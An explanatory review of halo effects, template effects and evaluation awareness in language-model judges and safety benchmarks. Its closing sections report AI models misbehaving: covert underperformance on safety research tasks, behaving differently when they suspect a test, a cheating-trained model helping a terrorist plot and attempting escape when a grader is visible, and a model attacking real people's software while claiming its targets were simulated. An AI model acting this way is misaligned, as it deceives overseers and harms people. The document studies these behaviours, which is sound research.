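When a judge marks one response on several criteria, its opinion on one criterion may change its mark on the next. This can link the scores in a way that a questionnaire's fixed formula cannot. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). US Army officers had rated their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could. Ratings of physique, for example, correlated at about 0.31 with ratings of intelligence and 0.39 with ratings of leadership. Thorndike concluded that each officer's general feeling about a man had influenced every rating, and called this a halo.

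Halo now means that one judge's scores for different criteria correlate more than the responses justify, so it can arise only when a rubric requires several scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which require one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which require a score on each of several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of many narrow yes-or-no questions. The paper defines a rubric's criteria as mutually independent units, but listing criteria separately does not ensure that a judge applies them independently.

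### How one judge's scores come to move together

Thorndike attributed the halo effect to a rater's overall impression. A judge likes a response, perhaps for its confident tone, and scores it higher on every criterion. Asking about one criterion at a time does not prevent this, because the judge reads the same confident response each time.

Earlier scores can also pull later ones towards them. Each part of a language model's output depends on what it has already written, so if it has just given a response 2 for correctness, that 2 can influence its score for completeness. Stureborg and colleagues reported this kind of anchoring in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024). Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes this anchoring, since the judge no longer sees its earlier scores.

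If the definitions of two criteria overlap, even a perfect judge will produce correlated scores. The rubric in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) includes remarks that short answers typically score higher on correctness and on conciseness. Correctness also includes following the user's style instructions, although style is a separate criterion. A long-winded answer can therefore lose marks on two criteria, even though the rubric includes an instruction not to mix criteria.

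Careful drafting reduces overlap between rubric criteria but may not eliminate it. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) presents a benchmark of consulting tasks with five criteria that were meant to be mutually exclusive. An expert with more than 15 years in the field condensed them from a longer draft. Two of these are data integrity, which covers whether the numbers are accurate, and execution precision, which covers whether the calculations are correct, so a single wrong calculation could count against both.

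The layout of a rubric may also invite equal marks. Many rubrics are grids with a row for each criterion and the same number of levels in every row, so a marker who has just chosen level 3 in one row can easily tick level 3 in the next. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (2014), Stephen Humphry and Sandra Heldsinger examined a rubric of this type from a large-scale writing test. They concluded that the aligned categories themselves threatened the validity of the scores. Their solution was to let the number of levels vary with the differences in quality that each criterion can capture.

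Language models are also sensitive to layout, although the evidence concerns a smaller feature, the order in which a prompt describes the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, shuffled the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5. On one benchmark, the correlation between the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and reference scores from GPT-4.1 fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 for GPT-4o, and rose from 0.43 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-V3. Each prompt contained a single criterion, so the experiment can't show whether a grid makes scores on different criteria more correlated.

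### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Feuer and colleagues used four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In a single output, the judge gave a five-level verdict on each of correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five supposedly distinct criteria behave almost like one.

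The correlations alone do not show how much of this was due to the halo effect. The models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to a version of GPT-4. A very weak model writes answers that are less correct, less complete and worse in style, so even a flawless judge would have found strong correlations. The overlapping definitions probably strengthened the correlations further.

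Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the overall verdict follows from the five marks. They looked for the weighted sum of marks that best predicts the verdict, and then allowed squares and products of marks as well. Even the more flexible formula left much of the variance in the verdicts unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained, with reasoning | Unexplained, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 26% |
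| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% | 87–91% |

These figures are surprising given the correlations above 0.93. If one impression determined every mark, it should also determine the overall verdict, so the marks should predict the verdict well. Noise in individual verdicts probably explains part of the discrepancy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B failed to give a readable mark in 13% to 17% of cases, which the researchers recorded as "no preference".

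Noise of this kind largely cancels when a model's score rests on hundreds of verdicts. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. They take this as a warning that such ratings hide uncertainty. The result also shows how scores on five criteria can rise and fall together across models while a judge's individual verdicts stay hard to predict.

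### Separating halo from real quality

Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so a raw correlation between criteria mixes halo with real quality. To see how the two combine, write the mark that a judge gives one response on one criterion as

x = q + h + s

where q is the real overall quality of the response, h is how much better or worse the judge thinks it is, and s is everything specific to that one mark, including noise. If the three parts are independent and the marks have variance 1, the marks for two criteria correlate across responses at

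r(raw) = σ²(q) + σ²(h)

A judge with no halo and a quality variance of 0.5 produces a raw correlation of 0.5. So does a judge with a quality variance of 0.3 and a halo variance of 0.2. Subtracting q from every mark tells them apart. The remainders are called residuals, and for two criteria they correlate at

r(residual) = σ²(h) / (σ²(h) + σ²(s))

This is 0 for the judge without halo and 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, for the judge with halo. The calculation treats real quality as a single dimension. If good grammar and good vocabulary correlate more strongly with each other than with good argument, some real correlation will remain in the residuals and look like halo.

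Researchers normally estimate q from several raters' marks on the same responses, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the number of raters. Suppose the raters have equally strong but unrelated halos, each rater marks five criteria, and the true residual correlation between a rater's marks on different criteria is 0.4. If the researcher estimates the quality of a response by averaging all its marks, the residual correlation comes out at −0.25 with one rater, 0.19 with two and 0.375 with 13. With few raters, each rater's own impression makes up a large part of the quality estimate, so subtracting the estimate removes much of the halo along with the quality.

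An impression that all the raters share does not appear in the residual correlation, because averaging their scores cannot distinguish it from quality. Language-model judges seem to share opinions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models and a classifier on seven sets of responses with graded human labels. On all seven, the machine judges agreed more with one another than with the labels. A low residual correlation in a panel of similar judges is therefore weak evidence that they have no halo effect.

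### An audit of essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the largest measurement of residual halo in these judges. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on the exam's five official competencies. The models gave all five scores in one short output, with no room for reasoning before or between them.

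Sunkavalli then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human raters. The model estimates the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency, and predicts every score from these estimates. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation among a judge's residuals on the five competencies.

The raw correlations among competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The residual correlations were much lower, averaging 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the least residual halo, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the most, at 0.49. Treating the raw correlations as halo would have overstated it by a factor of two or three for most judges.

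Sunkavalli had also predicted that the judges would show more halo than trained people. The comparison used ASAP, a public collection of student essays in English, in which two trained raters had scored every essay. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, and the pooled figure was 0.148. The judges' mean was 0.116 higher, just above the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

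However, the judges had marked Portuguese essays on one rubric and the people had marked English essays on another. After an independent review raised this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and analysed everyone together. The result reversed:

| English essays | Residual halo of the 11 judges | Residual halo of the two people |
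|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The two people's scores were the same in both analyses, but their halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. The effect of panel size described above could account for much of this rise. When Sunkavalli analysed the two people alone, each person's impression made up a large part of the quality estimate, but in the joint analysis 11 language models largely determined it. A person who likes an essay more than the language models do will have positive residuals on every trait, which the method counts as halo. Some of the human halo in the table may therefore be disagreement with the language models about how good the essays are.

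Sunkavalli regards the comparison with people as unresolved. The audit also discloses that perhaps nobody would have asked for the second check if the original prediction had clearly failed. For anyone correlating trait scores, the size of the halo matters more than whether people have it too. With a residual correlation of 0.26, two criteria with no real connection would still appear moderately related across responses.

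### Separate calls and the unit of analysis

In a later, exploratory test, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each competency. Residual halo fell in five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls stop earlier scores from anchoring later ones and remove the shared layout. They don't remove the judge's overall impression of the essay or any overlap between the competency definitions, which may account for the remaining 0.16.

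Part of the drop may simply come from random variation in the judges' output. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, so their output varied from run to run. When a single output contains all five scores, this variation can raise them all together. With separate calls, the variation is independent for each score, so the correlation falls even if the judge would give the essay the same scores on average.

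Feuer and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about separate scoring. They had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately, then compared the results with joint scoring. The models' ratings changed greatly, but their order stayed largely the same. The researchers concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found.

Both results can be right, because the audit correlates scores across essays, whereas the ranking compares models, each represented by its results on 500 queries. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each mark lies between models, 30% comes from an impression of the individual response that affects two marks equally, and 50% is specific to the mark. Inside any one model, the two marks correlate at 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 because of halo alone. If the models' true averages on the two criteria correlate at 0.9, the observed averages over 500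 responses correlate at

(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3/500) / (0.2 + 0.8/500) = 0.896

Without the halo, the result is 0.18 / (0.2 + 0.5/500), which is also 0.896. An impression that varies from response to response averages out, so separate calls can halve the halo across responses without changing the ranking of models.

A judge's impression of a model does not average out across conversations. A judge that favors one developer's polished style will give that developer's model higher scores on every criterion in every call. This form of halo can make two traits correlate even when their scores come from different conversations, as they do in Petrova and Burden's study.

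The stable ranking does not rule out a halo effect. A judge that favours one developer's style when it scores five criteria together will probably also favour it when it scores them one by one. The ranking is also insensitive to such an effect when the models differ in capability as much as OPT-125M and GPT-4 do. A better check would compare the correlations between criteria under joint and separate scoring, preferably among models of similar capability.

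### Does the judge build the whole from the parts?

When a judge's scores for separate attributes predict its overall score well, the judge appears to have weighed the attributes and combined them. *What makes the whole?* (Bhat and Varma, ICML 2026) tested whether judges do this, using four models, three prompts and four datasets covering summaries, dialogues and essays. The attribute scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores, a far better fit than Feuer and colleagues found with pairwise verdicts.

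A judge with only one opinion would produce an equally good fit. Let five attribute scores and an overall score each consist of the same impression, which makes up a share w of the variance, plus independent noise. The attribute scores then explain the following share of the variance in the overall score:

R² = 5w² / (1 + 4w)

This is 0.76 when w is 0.8 and 0.93 when w is 0.94. Those values span almost the whole range that Bhat and Varma observed, even though the imaginary judge never combines anything.

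Bhat and Varma's other tests suggest that real judges do not combine attributes as people do. They inferred how much each attribute mattered to the judges' overall scores and compared the resulting rankings with those for human raters. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. They also degraded particular traits in the texts and found that a good statistical fit did not guarantee that the scores would respond. The structure of the rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variance in how judges combined attributes, and the choice of model for 2.2%. An evaluator worried about halo may therefore gain more from changing the rubric than from upgrading the judge.

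### Damaging one attribute at a time

Degradation tests control for the tendency of good responses to be good in several ways. The experimenter takes a response, damages one attribute and has the judge score both versions on every criterion. Ideally, only the score for the damaged attribute falls. Suppose that scrambling the word order of a summary lowers its fluency score by one point and its factual accuracy score by half a point. The natural correlation between fluency and accuracy can't explain the drop in the accuracy score, because the two versions differ only in the damage.

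It is hard to damage only one quality of a text. Scrambling the sentences may also make the facts unclear, and the judge would then be right to lower both scores. Hu and colleagues addressed this problem in an early study of language-model judges, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024). They sorted common criteria into 11 aspects, designed 18 types of damage aimed at particular aspects, and had people annotate the effects. They found that the judges confused criteria with one another.

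*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied "criteria entanglement", a judge's tendency to give similar scores on all criteria even when a response is weaker on some. A language model edited responses to exploit this tendency, and the researchers counted how often a judge's score rose by at least a set amount. In creative writing, scores rose this much for 19% to 38% of edited responses, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% of unedited ones. In role-play dialogues, the ranges were 9% to 28% with the edit and 4% to 15% without it, though one judge, GPT-4o-mini, raised its score less often with the edit.

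The researchers attribute the weaker effect in role-play to a rubric that has the judge evaluate each dimension independently. But that rubric also deducts points for specified faults, whereas the creative-writing rubric uses broad ratings, so either difference could be responsible. The success rate is also an indirect measure of halo, because it shows only that a score rose. A degradation test would need to change only one attribute and show which criteria's scores moved.

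A judge can also ignore the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept the responses to medical questions fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. When the researchers kept the criterion fixed and compared a response meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it, the verdicts differed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

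Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and another small model generated the reversals, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. The result still shows a limit of separate scoring. Each verdict concerned a single criterion, and no earlier score could have anchored it. A judge that responds so little to the criterion will give related scores for different traits even when the evaluator scores each trait in a separate call.

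### What the remedies achieve

Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved residual halo in Sunkavalli's test, but it does not reliably make the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge 5,003 response-criterion pairs from nine sets of responses, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in the prompt. Comparing the two methods for each model on each set gives 27 comparisons, and accuracy against human labels differed clearly in only four of them.

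Two of the four differences favoured the whole rubric, both on essays by language learners, where it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 5.9 percentage points and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6.1. The other two favoured separate calls, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies. Only the gains on essays remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

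Switching between the two scoring methods changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts and 11.6% of Gemini's. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency, since Luna changed 13.8% of its verdicts and Gemini 7.4% when Rao and Callison-Burch reran identical whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the responses. On the essays, Luna's accuracy rose for syntax, vocabulary and phraseology when it was given the whole rubric, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. Its marks may have moved closer together, which would raise accuracy on some traits and lower it on others, but the experiment did not measure halo.

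Reducing halo does not always make scores more accurate. When the qualities being scored are truly correlated, a judge that is unsure about an essay's syntax can reduce its error by relying on its overall impression of the essay. Each score then becomes more accurate on average, but the correlations among the scores become too high. A method that gives the most accurate score for each criterion may therefore be unsuitable for studying how the criteria relate.

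Separate scoring also costs more. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, it took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. It can also produce false alarms. In *Curse of Knowledge*, judges looked for up to 20 faults in role-play dialogues. With all dimensions in one prompt, they never reported more than about 15, however many there were. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this ceiling, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

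The evidence for rewriting rubrics is thinner. Humphry and Heldsinger studied human markers. For language models, the main support is Bhat and Varma's finding that rubric structure matters more than the choice of model. Merging overlapping criteria, as Asthana and colleagues did, removes a known cause of correlation, but their benchmark did not test the effect of merging. Telling a judge to keep criteria separate seems to do little. Feuer and colleagues' rubric included that instruction and most correlations still exceeded 0.93, although they did not compare it with a version without the instruction.

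Averaging several runs of the same judge reduces noise but not the halo effect. Sunkavalli also calibrated each judge's severity against 100 human-scored essays. This cut the average error from 191 to 160 points on a 1,000-point scale, but a constant shift doesn't change the correlations between traits.

None of these methods removes a judge's bias toward a particular model's style. Preventing that bias from creating a correlation between two traits requires a separate judge for each trait, and the judges' biases must be unrelated.

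## Prompt templates and answer formats

Two tests with unrelated judges may still share a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which a researcher inserts each test item. A template may ask for a single letter, a number from 1 to 5, or an explanation before the answer. Some models handle a given template better than others. If honesty and harmlessness tests share a template, a model that handles it poorly can lose points on both.

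### When a template links two scores

Write a model's score on a trait as

score = T + A + G + E

where T and E are the trait and noise, as before. The method part is now split in two: A is the template's average effect on all models, which leaves correlations unchanged, and G is how far its effect on this model departs from that average. G, the model-by-template effect, differs between models and enters every score obtained with that template. If G is the same for both traits and unrelated to either of them, the covariance of the two scores is

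Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(T₁, T₂) + σ²(G)

The table gives honesty and harmlessness scores for three imaginary models in which the traits are uncorrelated. One template lowers every model's score by 10 points on each test. Another also lowers scores by 10 points on average, but the three models lose 20, 2 and 8 points.

| Model | No template effect | All lose 10 | Lose 20, 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 and 75 | 50 and 65 | 40 and 55 |
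| Second | 70 and 60 | 60 and 50 | 68 and 58 |
| Third | 80 and 75 | 70 and 65 | 72 and 67 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

The average scores are identical in the last two columns, so a check on how hard each template is would miss the problem.

With more realistic proportions the effect is smaller. If the trait makes up 60% of the variance in each score, the model-by-template effect 20% and noise 20%, two unrelated traits will correlate at 0.2. As with a shared judge, adding test items removes only noise, which raises the correlation towards 0.25. Averaging over four templates with unrelated effects cuts the template variance to a quarter, and the correlation falls to 5/85, or about 0.06. Averaging reduces only the effects of features that differ between the templates. Four rewordings of a multiple-choice question share the same format, so averaging over them doesn't correct for a model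 that handles multiple choice badly.

### Do templates affect models differently?

The most mechanical template effects arise in parsing, when a program extracts an answer from a model's output. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found some parsing effects that were nearly uniform across models and others that affected particular models.

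The prompt template for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, specifies a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items is a two-step route such as "west north". A model that follows the instruction gets these wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. This lowers nearly every model's score by about five points, so it hardly affects correlations. On another benchmark, Dyck, the scoring program could not score Llama-2-70B's output on any item. The resulting zero reflects how the model formats its answers, and it would recur on any other test with the same template and parser.

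To find such cases, Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark suite whose prompts began with worked examples. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on bAbI, Dyck and two other benchmarks with free-text answers scored by exact matching, compared with 0.74 on the other ten shared benchmarks. With only three models, rank correlations are very coarse (swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.5), but the models' outputs confirmed the problem, and the researchers dropped the four benchmarks.

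Scoring rules can also create spurious correlations. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on any question that had a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, so its score largely reflects its willingness to answer. If the same rule applies to several benchmarks, a model's caution will lower its score on each.

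Option order and labels matter most when no answer is correct. Suppose one test always puts the risky choice under A, and another always puts the dishonest choice under A. A model that favours A will then look both risky and dishonest. Shuffling the options cancels this effect on average, much as reverse-keyed items cancel a habit of agreeing. A preference for A does less harm on questions with a correct answer. If A is correct as often as B, always guessing A is no worse than guessing at random, and the preference lowers accuracy only when it changes an answer the model would otherwise have got right. Hasan and colleagues used yes/no questions to show that models differ in preferences of this kind.

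Worked examples in a prompt can also shift which labels a model chooses. Desai and colleagues gave the small model Phi-3.5-mini a few examples split evenly between "true" and "false", with no instruction about the answer format. Its answers moved towards an even split, although "false" was correct for 89.2% of the items. When the prompt included a format instruction, its answers were stable. They tried this on only one model, so their result doesn't show whether the size of the shift depends on the model.

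A change in ranking is better evidence of a model-specific effect, since a uniform shift would not change the order. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hida and colleagues where instruction wording and the choice of examples could completely flip the ranking of models on tests of social bias. Sakhawat and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as method variance and propose measuring it under several kinds of change at once. If a model's answers change a lot under translation but hardly at all under paraphrase, they would attribute the change to translation rather than to general instability in the model.

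The stated purpose of a task can also affect scores. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post by thezvi, describes an OpenAI evaluation with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the hidden rubric items when the prompt presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented it as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the effect. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. One of the researchers suggested that the model finds safety research tasks questionable but does not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, a set of tests that introduced every task as safety research would probably lower Astra's scores on all of them without affecting Sol's.

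### Benchmarks that group by design

Most collections of benchmarks mix several templates, so the effect of format has to be separated from differences in what the benchmarks measure. Desai and colleagues tried to do this with their full data set. They gave each benchmark a concept label, using HELM's categories where these existed and otherwise grouping benchmarks by how their developers described them. For example, they labelled both one developer's "content safety dataset" and another's test of "safety discrimination capabilities" as "safety detection". They ended up with 17 benchmarks under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias, refusal and privacy.

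They dropped the four benchmarks with parsing problems and four more on which the best model barely beat the median one. They then ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 and computed the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks.

Benchmarks with the same label correlated more strongly for capabilities than for safety, by 0.29 on average. Pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero. However, when summarisation was excluded, two capability benchmarks with different labels correlated about as strongly as two with the same label.

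Bias benchmarks allow a more direct comparison of trait and method, because several report separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a trait, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues instead found that correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were, on average, 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

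A shared template could produce this result, but so could different definitions of bias. In BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, a model might read that Maria and John go to the gym together and is then asked which of them is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. The fairness test in DecodingTrust has the model predict from a list of attributes whether someone earns over $50,000, then compares the predictions across race and gender. A model that knows more about real income inequality may do worse on this test. Close agreement between these two scores would be surprising, whatever their formats.

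The items also test abilities other than the one they are labeled as measuring. A model can fail the gym question because it holds a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The DecodingTrust score correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14, though its correlation with knowledge was negative. Both comparisons are of the strength of the correlations, regardless of sign.

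### Shared format against shared concept

To compare format and concept directly, Desai and colleagues ran a partial Mantel test on all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Each pair of benchmarks is one observation. The outcome is the correlation between the two rankings, and the predictors are whether the pair shares a concept and whether it shares a format. The test is called "partial" because it uses a regression to estimate the contribution of each predictor while holding the other fixed.

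Ordinary significance tests don't work on such data because the pairs overlap. With 20 benchmarks, each one appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. A Mantel test instead shuffles the benchmarks' identities many times, recomputes the regression each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a coefficient as large as the original.

The researchers first distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text scored by a language-model judge. They then merged the first two into a single category of formats not scored by a judge.

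| Coding of format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge-scored or not | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Both coefficients were statistically significant with three formats, but only the format coefficient was significant with two. Taken at face value, these results mean that whether a judge scored both benchmarks, or neither, is a better predictor of how well they agree than what they are meant to measure.

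However, format and concept are heavily confounded in this sample. The paper lists eight reasoning benchmarks, two comprehension benchmarks and ten refusal benchmarks. Judges scored nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so separating benchmarks by whether they were judge-scored is nearly the same as separating them by whether they measure refusal. In the two-format version of the analysis, the format and concept predictors differ for only 35 of the 190 benchmark pairs. Sixteen of these pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and the study finds capability concepts hard to tell apart. The other 19 all involve a single benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench.

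That benchmark's scores resembled those of a reasoning test more than those of a refusal test. They correlated at 0.50 with scores on questions from the US law school admission test and at 0.51 with scores on synthetic reasoning problems, and the benchmark clustered with other multiple-choice benchmarks. But choosing the safer of two options is a different task from refusing a dangerous request. A model might recognise the safe option every time and still comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its refusals. The format and the content changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

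General ability could also inflate the format coefficient. Stronger models tend to do better on both reasoning and comprehension. None of those ten benchmarks used a judge, so their correlations count as agreement between benchmarks with the same format. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general dimension and suggest doing so in future work.

Rescoring four suites of refusal and over-refusal tests with Llama-3.3-70B instead of the default judge, Qwen3-30B, left the gap between the format and concept coefficients at 0.58. This rules out a quirk of Qwen3-30B, but the gap could still come from sharing a judge, since Llama-3.3-70B scored all four suites. Giving each suite a different judge would be a better test. The gap was larger among the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards (0.84) than among the 27 older ones (0.43), so weak early models don't explain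 it.

The study shows that benchmarks with similar designs rank models similarly, and that the benchmarks' labels poorly predict which ones will agree. It can't show how much of the agreement the format causes. Measuring that would require giving the same models the same content in each format.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Desai and colleagues found a clear negative correlation, −0.42 on average, between one pair of safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Higher scores are better on both, so the negative correlation means that models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

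A simple model shows when this happens. Let d be how well a language model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and c how readily it refuses anything at all. On a suitable scale,

refusal score = d + c

over-refusal score = d − c

If d and c are independent, the covariance of the two scores is σ²(d) − σ²(c), so the correlation is negative when models differ more in their readiness to refuse than in their discernment. Ignoring noise, a correlation of −0.42 would mean that readiness to refuse accounts for 71% of the variation and discernment for 29%. This estimate is rough because the figure is an average over many pairs of benchmarks with different prompts.

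The algebra is the same as for forward and reversed questionnaire items, where c would be a response bias. Here c also matters outside the evaluation, because a model that refuses too readily will do so with real users as well. A developer who changes only that readiness will improve one score and worsen the other, so the trade-off is real, but it can be avoided because better discernment raises both scores. The correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones, which may mean that developers have made progress on discernment, although samples of 27 and 26 models leave a lot of uncertainty.

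Part of the negative correlation could still come from the scoring. In several of the suites, the same default judge scored responses to both kinds of prompt. If it treats a hedged answer as a partial refusal, models that hedge will score better on refusal and worse on over-refusal. The correlation was −0.48 with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, so the effect is not specific to one judge, but both judges may score hedging in the same way.

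Desai and colleagues also predicted whether a model would pass each item, first from one ability shared by both benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. They compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passed item gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal, the largest gain for any pair of concepts, compared with 0.012 among capability benchmarks. This gain may add little evidence beyond the −0.42 correlation, because a single shared ability cannot represent two scores that move in opposite directions.

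### Tests that models recognise

A template can also reveal that a prompt is a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could create correlations between otherwise unrelated traits. If some models recognize tests more often than others, and behave better when they do, they will look more honest, more harmless and more careful.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Models also differ in how much suspicion affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32%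 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

As with templates, only differences between models can create a correlation. Suppose suspicion of being tested adds 20 points to every score, and models suspect a test in 57% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. The most suspicious model then gains about five points more on every trait than the least suspicious one. The risk of a spurious correlation is therefore greatest while some models recognise tests and others don't. Once they all do, only differences in how they react can create one.

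An OpenAI study of six models, published in November 2026, shows that models do not necessarily behave better when they suspect a test. Researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models said they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

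The models' success seems to depend more on what they thought was being tested than on whether they suspected a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model could therefore score higher on one trait because it correctly identifies the test's purpose and lower on another because it misidentifies it, which would weaken the correlation between the two traits or even make it negative.

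Only the differences between the six models' losses could affect correlations. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, so some of this variation may reflect differences in the tasks. Despite these differences, OpenAI notes that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The comparison covered only one trait, respecting warnings, so it can't show whether a model with a large loss on that trait would also have a large loss on another, such as honesty.

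Some evidence suggests that one cue can change several behaviours together. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to make it escape onto the internet. When the prompt mentioned grading and the environment contained a visible grader, the researchers could get it to help with the plot and try to escape. A template with a visible grader would therefore lower this model's scores on several traits and might leave a normally trained model's scores unchanged.

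This model's training was extreme, but ordinary models also reason about grading. Researchers at OpenAI found that this reasoning became more frequent during some of the capabilities training of o3 and later models, and that the increase occurred across alignment tests, capability tests and games. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

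A model can also use the belief that a situation is artificial as an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

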